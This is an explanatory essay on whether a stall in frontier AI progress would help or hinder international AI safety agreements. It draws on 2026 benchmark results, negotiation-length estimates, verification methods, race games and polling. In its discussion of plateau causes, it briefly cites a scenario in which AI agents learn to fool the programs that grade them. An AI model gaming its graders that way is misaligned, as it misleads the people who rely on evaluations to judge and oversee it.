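# Would a plateau in AI progress make international safety agreements easier or harder?

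## What a plateau is and what an agreement would limit

A plateau in artificial intelligence (AI) progress is a period of a year or more in which the most capable AI systems, known as the frontier, improve little, whatever the cause. A safety agreement is an understanding between states meant to reduce severe risks from AI. It can range from a hotline for reporting accidents to limits on what anyone may build, verified by inspections. Governments have so far discussed such agreements while AI was improving quickly. If it stopped improving for some years, negotiators would face a different problem, and it is hard to tell in advance whether that problem would be easier.

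A plateau could make agreements easier in some ways and harder in others. Treaties take years to negotiate, and it is easier to write rules for a technology that isn't changing. But governments rarely spend political effort on a danger that seems to have stopped growing, and a state that has fallen behind may see a plateau as its best chance to catch up. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and treats cooperation between nations as a separate uncertainty.

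### The pace of progress in 2026

AI progress has not plateaued as of December 2026. One measure of its pace is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out by trial what the moves do and what counts as winning. Players score higher the fewer moves they need compared with humans. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that people could solve every game and that frontier AI systems scored below 1% as of March.

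By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, but only with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it has written for itself. The run with the adapter cost less. News reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's later *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the July score came from the standard setup, so the two scores are not comparable. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for the autumn models, which allow a fairer comparison over time.

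| 2026 | System | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier systems | below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

Even on the stricter setup, the best score rose from under 1% to 81.2% in eight months. Scores in the adapter column were near the maximum by September, so they can rise little further, however much frontier models improve. The foundation plans a successor test for early 2027.

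A single benchmark is weak evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

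Todd's forecasts were among the bolder ones, yet he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By early December 2026, AI had helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Faisal credits the proof to Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude. Todd says he was wrong partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He set his estimates about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued.

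The review is a limited guide to the future. It covers a year and a half, much of it concerns benchmarks, and its author already leaned towards fast progress. Forecasters were also right about some things, including that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A plateau in 2027 or later is still possible. But the review shows that well-informed people have recently underestimated AI progress, which matters for any government that is thinking of planning around a slowdown.

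### Four causes

AI progress could plateau if researchers run out of ideas or training data. In the plateau scenario of *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, a "data wall" limits progress and AI agents learn to fool the programs that grade them. Models already reason better than the scenario describes for 2026, but progress could still stall for these reasons.

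An earlier ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, suggests how such a stall might end. From 2019 to 2024 developers trained ever larger language models, which improved on most benchmarks but made little headway on this one. Then OpenAI built o1 and o3, which spend extra computation reasoning through a problem before they answer, and scores on the test rose sharply. A general plateau could end just as abruptly, at whichever company or laboratory found the missing method. If firms had kept building data centres in the meantime, the accumulated computing power, called an overhang, would make the next advance faster.

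Progress could also plateau because investors lose patience. American investment stalls in the Centre for Future Generations scenario too, while Europe builds on openly available models. A collapse in funding would leave knowledge and existing data centres largely in place, so progress could resume once money returned. Revenue is currently ahead of forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. A long stall in capabilities might itself scare investors away, so one cause of a plateau could bring on another.

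A plateau caused by a shortage of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems, would work differently. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), discusses uncertainty about such inputs separately from uncertainty about progress itself. New factories and power plants take years to build and are hard to hide, so rivals would probably see this kind of plateau ending, though they might not agree on who caused it. In the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) lists regulation of chip production and trade among the ways to slow AI. A government that restricts a rival's chips has made a policy choice, while the rival faces a shortage, so the two are unlikely to enter negotiations with the same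 attitude.

The remaining cause of a plateau is a pause, meaning a halt or slowdown that governments or companies choose. Grace includes halting whole categories of work until researchers are confident they are safe. Companies are now openly discussing such proposals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that AI companies adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with his own data and an offer to collaborate on shared measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

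A pause in AI development that states choose together is already an agreement, so the remaining question is whether it would last or lead to a stronger one. The harder case is a plateau caused by technical or financial limits when governments have not agreed on anything.

### Real or perceived, shared or one-sided, early or late

Governments act on what they believe about frontier AI, but outsiders see little of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. The company proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

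Access to a developer's evidence does not by itself settle how much AI is speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The report adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

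Public measures can mislead too. Progress looks flat on a benchmark once models near the maximum score. It also looks flat early on a very hard benchmark, where a doubling from 2% to 4% hardly shows on a chart although, as Todd notes, it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Pretraining loss, which Kaplan published for Anthropic and Pachocki for OpenAI, measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It has been falling at both companies, but it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A government watching loss alone could announce a plateau while capabilities kept rising. It could also miss a real plateau if companies kept releasing products that made better use of the same underlying models.

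Whether both rivals share the plateau matters at least as much. A missing idea would hold everyone back until somebody found it, but a chip shortage or a funding collapse might affect only one country. If only the leader stalled, the follower could keep improving for some time by catching up, so officials in Washington might see a plateau while those in Beijing saw steady progress. The current gap is visible in ARC Prize's results, where the October model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an older reasoning test, and Google's model from the same month scored 91.3%.

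Timing is the last of these features. Hobbs and colleagues include a scenario called "Progress Stalls", in which, according to a summary in The Northlines, AI in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs substantial human help. Existing systems keep spreading through the economy. If progress stopped at a level like that, before systems could cause a catastrophe, governments would be negotiating about a danger that some of them did not believe in. If it stopped after dangerous systems existed, the danger would be easier to demonstrate, but a ban on building better systems would leave the existing ones in place, so negotiators would have to address who holds them and what they may do with them.

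### Three grades of agreement

Safety agreements differ in how much states must give up. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in 2026, improve communication but do not limit capabilities. Limits on use go further. States keep their systems but promise not to use them in certain ways, for instance to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. Verified development limits cap or stop the building of more capable systems and give each party some way to check on the others.

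Two governments could set up a hotline at almost any pace of progress, since they give up little by doing so. Limits on use become more urgent if a plateau arrives late, because existing systems are then the problem. Whether a plateau helps diplomacy matters mostly for verified limits on development, because a state that agrees to one gives up future advances, and a plateau changes how much those advances seem to be worth. Pachocki's proposal outlines a development limit, with a measurable threshold and a condition for crossing it, but it covers companies rather than states. Kaplan cautions that using loss to set the threshold has several drawbacks.

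### When an agreement holds

An agreement holds when each side gains more from mutual restraint, after subtracting the burden of verification, than it expects to gain from cheating. How easily this condition is met depends heavily on how risky the technology is, as some simple games in Grace's essay show. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In the riskier versions, building by either player may also destroy everything, and then both lose their ten. The table gives one player's expected result.

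| | No risk of disaster | Even odds of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no risk of disaster, building is the better move whatever the rival does, and the resulting arms race leaves both players worse off than if both had held back. If disaster is certain, nobody who understood the game would build, so no treaty would be necessary. Grace compares this to the whole world not eating sand. At a 50% chance of disaster, the best move is to copy the rival, and with Grace's numbers copying replaces racing once the chance passes 45%. Grace says she made up the numbers, and she argues only that a race is less inevitable than people tend to assume.

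The kind of agreement that would work depends on how large the risk seems. When it seems small, each side is tempted to cheat even if the other is honest, so a deal needs checks and penalties strong enough to remove the temptation. When it seems substantial, each side mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back. Two governments looking at the same technology may disagree about which situation they are in.

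In the game, a plateau can be represented as a lower chance that an attempt to build succeeds. If every attempt succeeds and the risk of disaster is one in five, building alone is worth +5. When both sides build, each expects to lose 3, so each would give up as much as 3 units for checks that reliably ended the race. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, and a failed attempt uses up its one unit and changes nothing else, building alone is worth −0.4 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But the expected loss from a rival's building also falls, from 10 units to 1, and since neither side wants to build, inspectors would have nothing to prevent until the odds improved. Whether a government would pay for inspectors anyway depends on how long it expects the plateau to last and whether it thinks it would notice the end in time.

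## The view that a plateau gives diplomacy time

AI systems improve within months, while governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty and engineers need years to build tools to verify compliance. Supporters of this view argue that if AI stopped improving for a while, the slower work could catch up. They can add that a treaty is easier to write when the technology isn't changing, and that states give up less by holding back when the next advance looks modest. Most writers who make these points are arguing for a pause, so their reasons apply only in part to a plateau that nobody chose.

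### How long negotiations take

The most detailed estimate comes from Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023). Guest estimated how long it would take the United States, China and possibly other countries to sign an agreement regulating the training of AI systems, counting from a "risk awareness moment", when concern about extreme AI risk makes drastic measures possible. Guest's best guess was about four years, with 90% confidence that it would take between two and eight.

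Guest began with the average duration of five kinds of past agreement and gave each kind a weight.

| Kind of agreement | Weight | Mean duration (years) | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
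| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| The subset of these that a great power proposed and that concern security | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 |

Guest then shortened the average to four years, mainly because leaders who feared a catastrophe would probably negotiate faster than their predecessors did.

The average depends heavily on the safeguards agreements, under which countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites. These agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute about two fifths of the total, and without them the average falls to 3.3 years. Their durations run from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its safeguards agreement came into force, whereas the other durations end at signature. Still, this is the only one of the five kinds that consists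 entirely of inspection arrangements, which would probably be among the hardest parts of an AI treaty too.

All five kinds include only agreements that countries eventually made, so four years is an estimate of how long a successful negotiation takes. Guest found no good data on how often proposed agreements fail, and put the chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously at only about 40%, even if the public and officials in both countries were alarmed and advocates pushed hard.

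In 2023, Guest thought that neither country had yet reached the necessary level of concern. By September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both are confidence-building measures and do not limit development. If Guest's estimate is counted from September 2026, a treaty that did limit development would arrive in about 2030, or anywhere from 2028 to 2034.

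Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion from the history of arms control. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, the company says that verification regimes like that of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and adds, "We don't have that long." A plateau of several years would ease that constraint.

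### Building the tools

Much of the technology that governments would need to verify a limit on AI development does not exist yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues judged that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready soonest, and that states could probably get around hardware-based checks until researchers had made substantial progress.

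The time needed to prepare for verification depends on the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that adding a secure monitoring processor to existing chips would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. A chip that can run AI systems but cannot practically train them would take at least two years to develop, and longer to mass-produce. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in.

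Most of these lead times fit within Guest's four years, so engineers and diplomats could work in parallel. A plateau does not guarantee that anyone will start the engineering, though. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them (Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, so that a later government has the option of using them. Scher and Thiergart think that working verification could itself prompt an agreement, as it has before. On that view, a plateau would help even if no talks were under way, as long as somebody paid for the engineering.

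### Writing rules for a technology that stands still

A treaty has to state what it forbids, and for AI the usual proposal is a cap on training compute. Such a cap goes out of date quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that trend held through a four-year negotiation, a developer could stay under a cap set at the start and still build a system that would have needed 81 times the cap when talks began. Hardware also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to Scher and Thiergart. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability by a factor of about 230 in four years.

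Something like this has already happened to a domestic rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Defining the hardware is difficult too. Scher and Thiergart note that US officials had to revise the definition of an advanced AI chip in their export controls.

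*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts AI with the thinning of the ozone layer, which was slow and roughly linear. Governments had time to sign the Vienna Convention of 1985 without binding limits and agree on those later. The paper argues that because AI moves so fast, an AI agreement could require restrictions from its first stage, and that seeing those restrictions work might help the parties specify when to relax them. During a plateau, AI would be more like the ozone problem. Governments could sign a general framework, collect evidence about existing systems, and then write detailed rules that would not be obsolete by the time they were finished.

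This advantage would be smaller if the best systems stopped improving but developers kept finding ways to match them with less compute. A compute cap would then become less effective over time, and more countries could reach the frontier each year. A limit on what systems can do would remain more effective, but evaluators would need reliable tests for it.

How a plateau ends also matters. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, steady progress at a threefold rate would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but sudden jumps might give very little. The draft also acknowledges that the agreement would not be robust against a new approach to AI that needed far less compute. Definitions that diplomats perfected during a plateau would describe the technology that had stalled. Because a different technology might end the plateau, they would need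 a quick procedure for changing the terms.

### A smaller prize for winning

The argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes an enormous prize. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument before attacking it. AGI would match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and on this argument, whoever controlled it alone would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to dominate everyone else. In a game with two players, each scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, that player scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Only the order of the scores matters, not their exact values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing the race would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage, since the winner could not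 dominate the others and they might catch up.

A plateau could change which choice scores higher. Suppose a lead is worth so little during a plateau that a player racing alone scores 2.5 rather than 4. Each player would then prefer to hold back if the other did, scoring 3 instead of 2.5, but would still race if it expected the other to race, scoring 2 instead of 0. If falling behind also became less harmful, so that a player holding back alone scored more than 2, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other player did.

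Game theorists call the middle situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Grace's game with even odds of disaster is also a stag hunt, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argues that the real AI race may already have this structure.

Expectations can decide the outcome of such a game. A government that assumes its rival will cheat will race, and the rival will race in response. Extra years would let each side show that it is reliable in small matters, such as answering incident reports, before the other trusts it with large ones. But a plateau also makes restraint harder to recognise, because a country that stops when nobody knows how to advance hasn't shown that it would stop if progress were possible.

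### How much time a plateau would add

Whether a plateau gives diplomacy enough extra time depends on its length, minus any delay it causes in starting talks, minus the time lost because overhang makes progress faster afterwards. As an illustration, if faster progress cancelled a quarter of the plateau, the time gained would be three quarters of its length, minus any delay in starting talks.

| Length of plateau | Lost afterwards | Gain if talks are already under way | Gain if talks start a year late | Gain if talks wait until the plateau ends |
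|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.75 | +2.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| 6 years | 1.5 | +4.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |

With a one-year delay, a plateau has to last about 16 months before it gives diplomacy any extra time. If governments do nothing until progress resumes, a longer plateau leaves them worse off than a shorter one.

Suppose that without a plateau, negotiators would have two years before the systems they want to prevent arrive. If talks start a year late, plateaus of one, three and six years would give them 1.75, 3.25 and 5.5 years. Only the six-year plateau would leave enough time for Guest's four-year negotiation. If talks were already under way, the three-year plateau would also be enough, giving them 4.25 years. None of the three plateaus would be long enough in either case for the eight-year negotiation at the top of Guest's range. On these numbers,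 starting talks before a plateau would help a lot, which is a reason to care whether the new US–China dialogue continues through one.

An added year may not always help once an agreement is in force, contrary to what the calculation assumes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have both paused AI development and finds that the response window, the time each has to act on a secret advance by the other, shrinks as the pause goes on. It shrinks faster when the countries are more alike. A treaty that seemed safe in its first year could therefore need closer monitoring in its fifth. The window could also shrink during a plateau if both countries kept adding compute.

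### What the extra years would be for

Several recent arguments for slowing AI down explain why more time would help. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others for a deal between the major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare", and he and his co-authors worry that governments would otherwise have too little time to work out their policies.

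A shorter delay might also be worth having. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that spending an extra year or two on making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. The models of 2026 are strong enough, so the value of a plateau would depend partly on when it arrived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposing argument that a plateau would slow safety research too, because researchers need increasingly capable systems both to study and to help with the work.

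Amodei also expects a slower pace to leave more time for public debate. The last of his three steps is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and signal seriousness to China, and then to negotiate. A plateau would provide time but would not signal seriousness, because China would have no reason to see a technical stall in American laboratories as a concession.

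Carlsmith is hopeful because political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform daily life. This could happen during a plateau, because businesses and governments would keep adopting existing systems and running into their faults, though it would happen faster if the systems were improving.

### The reply that alarm matters more than time

Extra time helps only if governments use it, and frightened governments may not need much. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that grave threats can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the 1963 test ban less than ten months after the missile crisis ended. Seventeen days after the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to act against the financing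 of terrorism.

Both agreements took far less than four years, but neither is a close match for an AI treaty. The Security Council's resolution took effect without ratification and required little of the great powers that they did not already want. Talks on a test ban had begun four years before the missile crisis, so the diplomats of 1963 were finishing work already under way. The test ban's history gives some support to the idea that quiet years are useful if someone spends them preparing.

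The crises do show that negotiations go faster when the parties are more eager to finish them. Guest cut the historical average of 4.5 years to four on the assumption that fear would hurry leaders along, but also warned that even motivated governments might stall to learn more about the risk before committing themselves. A plateau would make leaders less afraid and give them more reason to wait, so four years is probably too low an estimate for talks held during one. In the example above, a three-year plateau with talks starting a year late leaves 3.25 years, which is already less than four. The supporters' case is strongest if the plateau comes after the alarm, when talks are already under way.

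## The view that a plateau removes the urgency

Extra time helps only if governments stay worried enough to negotiate. Anton Leicht, a researcher on the politics of AI, argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024) that a plateau would make them relax. Leicht was writing about regulation in general, but the argument matters even more for treaties, because several governments have to stay interested at the same time.

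### How complacency would set in

Impressive new models and new kinds of harm keep AI on politicians' agendas. A plateau would bring fewer of both, so Leicht expects officials to feel relieved and lose interest in regulation. Companies would want progress to resume and would press governments to cut safeguards in the name of innovation.

The people best able to resist that pressure would have lost influence. Many advocates of regulation won attention by warning that the danger was growing fast, and a plateau would seem to prove them wrong. Leicht compares them to the boy who cried wolf. Officials would distrust both the proposals that rested on those warnings and the advocates themselves when they gave new warnings. When progress resumed, the overhang could make it very fast, and flaws in new systems would do more damage because people would already depend on AI. Governments would then be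 badly prepared for the period of greatest risk.

Some of this distrust would be fair, since a failed forecast is a reason to discount the next one. But advocates can lose credibility even when they hedge. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) gives the example of warnings that AI could help people create pathogens. Policy organisations usually added caveats, but these got lost in short meetings and press coverage. When later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the organisations that had stressed it lost credibility, even though AI was still improving.

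In 2024, Leicht advised advocates to mention the possibility of plateaus in advance, and governments to build up their own expertise. Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, argues that it had become too late to hedge, because sceptics would treat any new caveat as a sign of collapse. It advises advocates to keep quiet if investors lost confidence, until interest revived. Leicht expected AI progress to survive a market crash, since companies had already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centres. Officials might therefore conclude that AI had stalled when only share prices had fallen.

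### The reaction to GPT-5

Many people had expected GPT-5 to be a bigger advance. After its release, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-5* that Washington was rapidly deciding that the model was a failure, that AI would not improve much more and that AGI was no longer a worry. Mowshowitz himself thought the models were good and the launch botched. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, quotes an article that credits earlier models, from GPT-4 to o3, with making officials take AGI seriously. The article expresses concern that GPT-5 had undone much of that progress.

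The complacency did not last. *AI #162*, a 2026 newsletter, notes that the story of AI "hitting a wall" had become popular several times without justification, and quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball as saying that influential Americans on Twitter had largely dropped it. These accounts come from people who follow AI closely and wanted officials to take it seriously, so they are weak evidence of how widespread the complacency was, but they do suggest that it can spread within weeks of one disappointing product. Officials changed their minds again after better models appeared, and in a real plateau no such models would appear.

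### The chance of serious negotiations

Oliver Guest's concept of a risk awareness moment, the point at which a group becomes alarmed enough for drastic measures, helps to estimate the harm complacency would do. The group might be the public, senior officials or the staff of AI companies, and some of these groups may never reach that point. The moment can follow a single alarming event, known as a "warning shot", or a gradual build-up of concern.

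Guest thought a treaty regulating AI training would require such a moment among senior officials, and probably the public, in the United States or China. One country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining. Guest also expected alarm to reach both countries at about the same time, since people in both would see the same accidents and publications. By the same reasoning, a plateau would leave both without alarming news at the same time.

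Guest estimates a 40% chance of serious negotiations after such a moment, meaning talks that would eventually succeed if no catastrophe came first. The estimate comes from multiplying two personal judgements, which gives 42%. The first, 60%, is roughly the chance that the United States and its allies would be willing in principle to make such an agreement with China. Fear of catastrophe raised this figure, while distrust of China and the burden of inspections lowered it. The second, 70%, is the chance that the two sides would then negotiate seriously rather than fail over terms such as verification.

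A plateau would probably lower the first figure, because governments would be less afraid, and might raise the second, because each side would give up less by accepting limits. If the first fell to 40% and the second rose to 90%, their product would be 36%. Because the second figure cannot exceed 100%, easier bargaining could not restore Guest's original estimate if the first fell below 42%. The calculation assumes that the alarm has happened. If a plateau halved the chance of the alarm, it would also halve the chance of a treaty reached by this route.

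### How public attention rises and fades

Political scientists have studied this kind of decline in other fields. In a 1972 article on the environment, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups know about a problem. Then the public becomes alarmed about it, but is confident that society can solve it. In the third stage, people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem receives only occasional attention, whether or not anyone has solved it.

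Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reproduces part of the article, compares the pattern with the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, which traces how enthusiasm for a new technology rises and falls. With AI, investors and voters could lose interest at the same time.

Downs expected concern about the environment to last longer than concern about most issues. By 1995, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows thought journalists were giving the environment one day a year. She also described a backlash much like the one Leicht predicts (Meadows, 1995). Once the public was frightened, reporters looked for doubters and condescended to the people who had given the warnings. Meadows was sure the subject would become fashionable again.

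Later research supports only part of Downs's account. Political scientists tested it in 1985, using changes in federal government organisations to measure activity in different areas of American policy. They found cycles, but at different times in different areas, and activity usually peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Critics have since argued that Downs proposed too many stages and overlooked how one issue can keep another in the news. The second criticism matters for AI, which voters connect with jobs, privacy and many other issues besides catastrophe.

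### What worries the public

Americans were worried about AI in 2026. In a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In May, YouGov (2026) had found 71% saying "too fast". Roser (2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*) compared five surveys with different wording and found that in each one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

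Public concern about AI has hardly changed in the past three years, although it should have risen steeply if it depended on the pace of progress. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in 2025, a year that Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) describes as dominated by talk of an AI slowdown. Pew gives only one figure a year, though, so it could have missed a short dip.

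Other measures have moved more. According to Gallup (2026), American attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports from the same survey that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The earlier improvement came while AI was advancing quickly, so a slower pace is not the only thing that reassures people.

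A plateau would affect some worries more than others. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll on several possible consequences of AI's growth. The last column of the table is a judgement about each one, not a poll result.

| Possible consequence | Adults who see a "high risk" | Could it get worse during a plateau? |
|---|---|---|
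| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Yes, if existing systems are capable enough |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | Yes, as more employers adopt AI |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% | Yes, as people rely on it more |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | Yes, as more employers adopt AI |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | Probably not much, unless existing systems are already that dangerous |

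A plateau would most ease the worry about extinction, which is also the least common worry in the table. The share of people who report it depends on the question. In a September Quinnipiac University poll that Roser cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38% were very concerned, close to the 33% in the ABC poll.

Most of the other worries would continue. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Respondents interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* included a truck driver who feared that self-driving lorries would take his job and a teacher who was worried about children and privacy. In a later ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes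 a Political Crisis*, Leicht argues that even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics. Employers could cause that much unemployment with the systems they already have.

A plateau would probably not make the American public indifferent to AI, but it could change what people want from their government. Voters worried about jobs or children can ask for labour laws and age limits, which a country can pass on its own. Extinction is the worry that most directly supports an international limit on development, and support for such a limit would probably fall sooner than support for domestic regulation.

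Public alarm also puts little pressure on governments. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% put more trust in the Democrats and 21% in the Republicans, so neither party has a clear advantage. American polls also don't show what other signatories would accept. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports a Gallup study that found wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be the most fearful about AI's future effects.

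### What could outlast the alarm

Downs thought that institutions founded during a period of alarm usually survive it and continue to have some effect. The 1985 research broadly supports this, since governments that had created an organisation more often replaced it later than left it without a successor. Leicht regards the government AI safety institutes founded from 2023 as the main success of the first wave of AI policy. They met less opposition than regulation did, and they could build expertise and a reputation to use when interest returned. Britain's Labour government mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's safety commitments.

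Institutions can still be fragile. Leicht wrote in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* in March 2025 that the US government had nearly closed its institute by accident. Even if an institute stays open, it can keep testing models and preparing inspection methods without persuading a president to sign anything. This reply to Leicht's argument therefore depends on timing, like the one in the last section. A dialogue between governments is more likely to survive a plateau if it already has a staff and regular meetings when the plateau begins than if it exists only in a summit statement.

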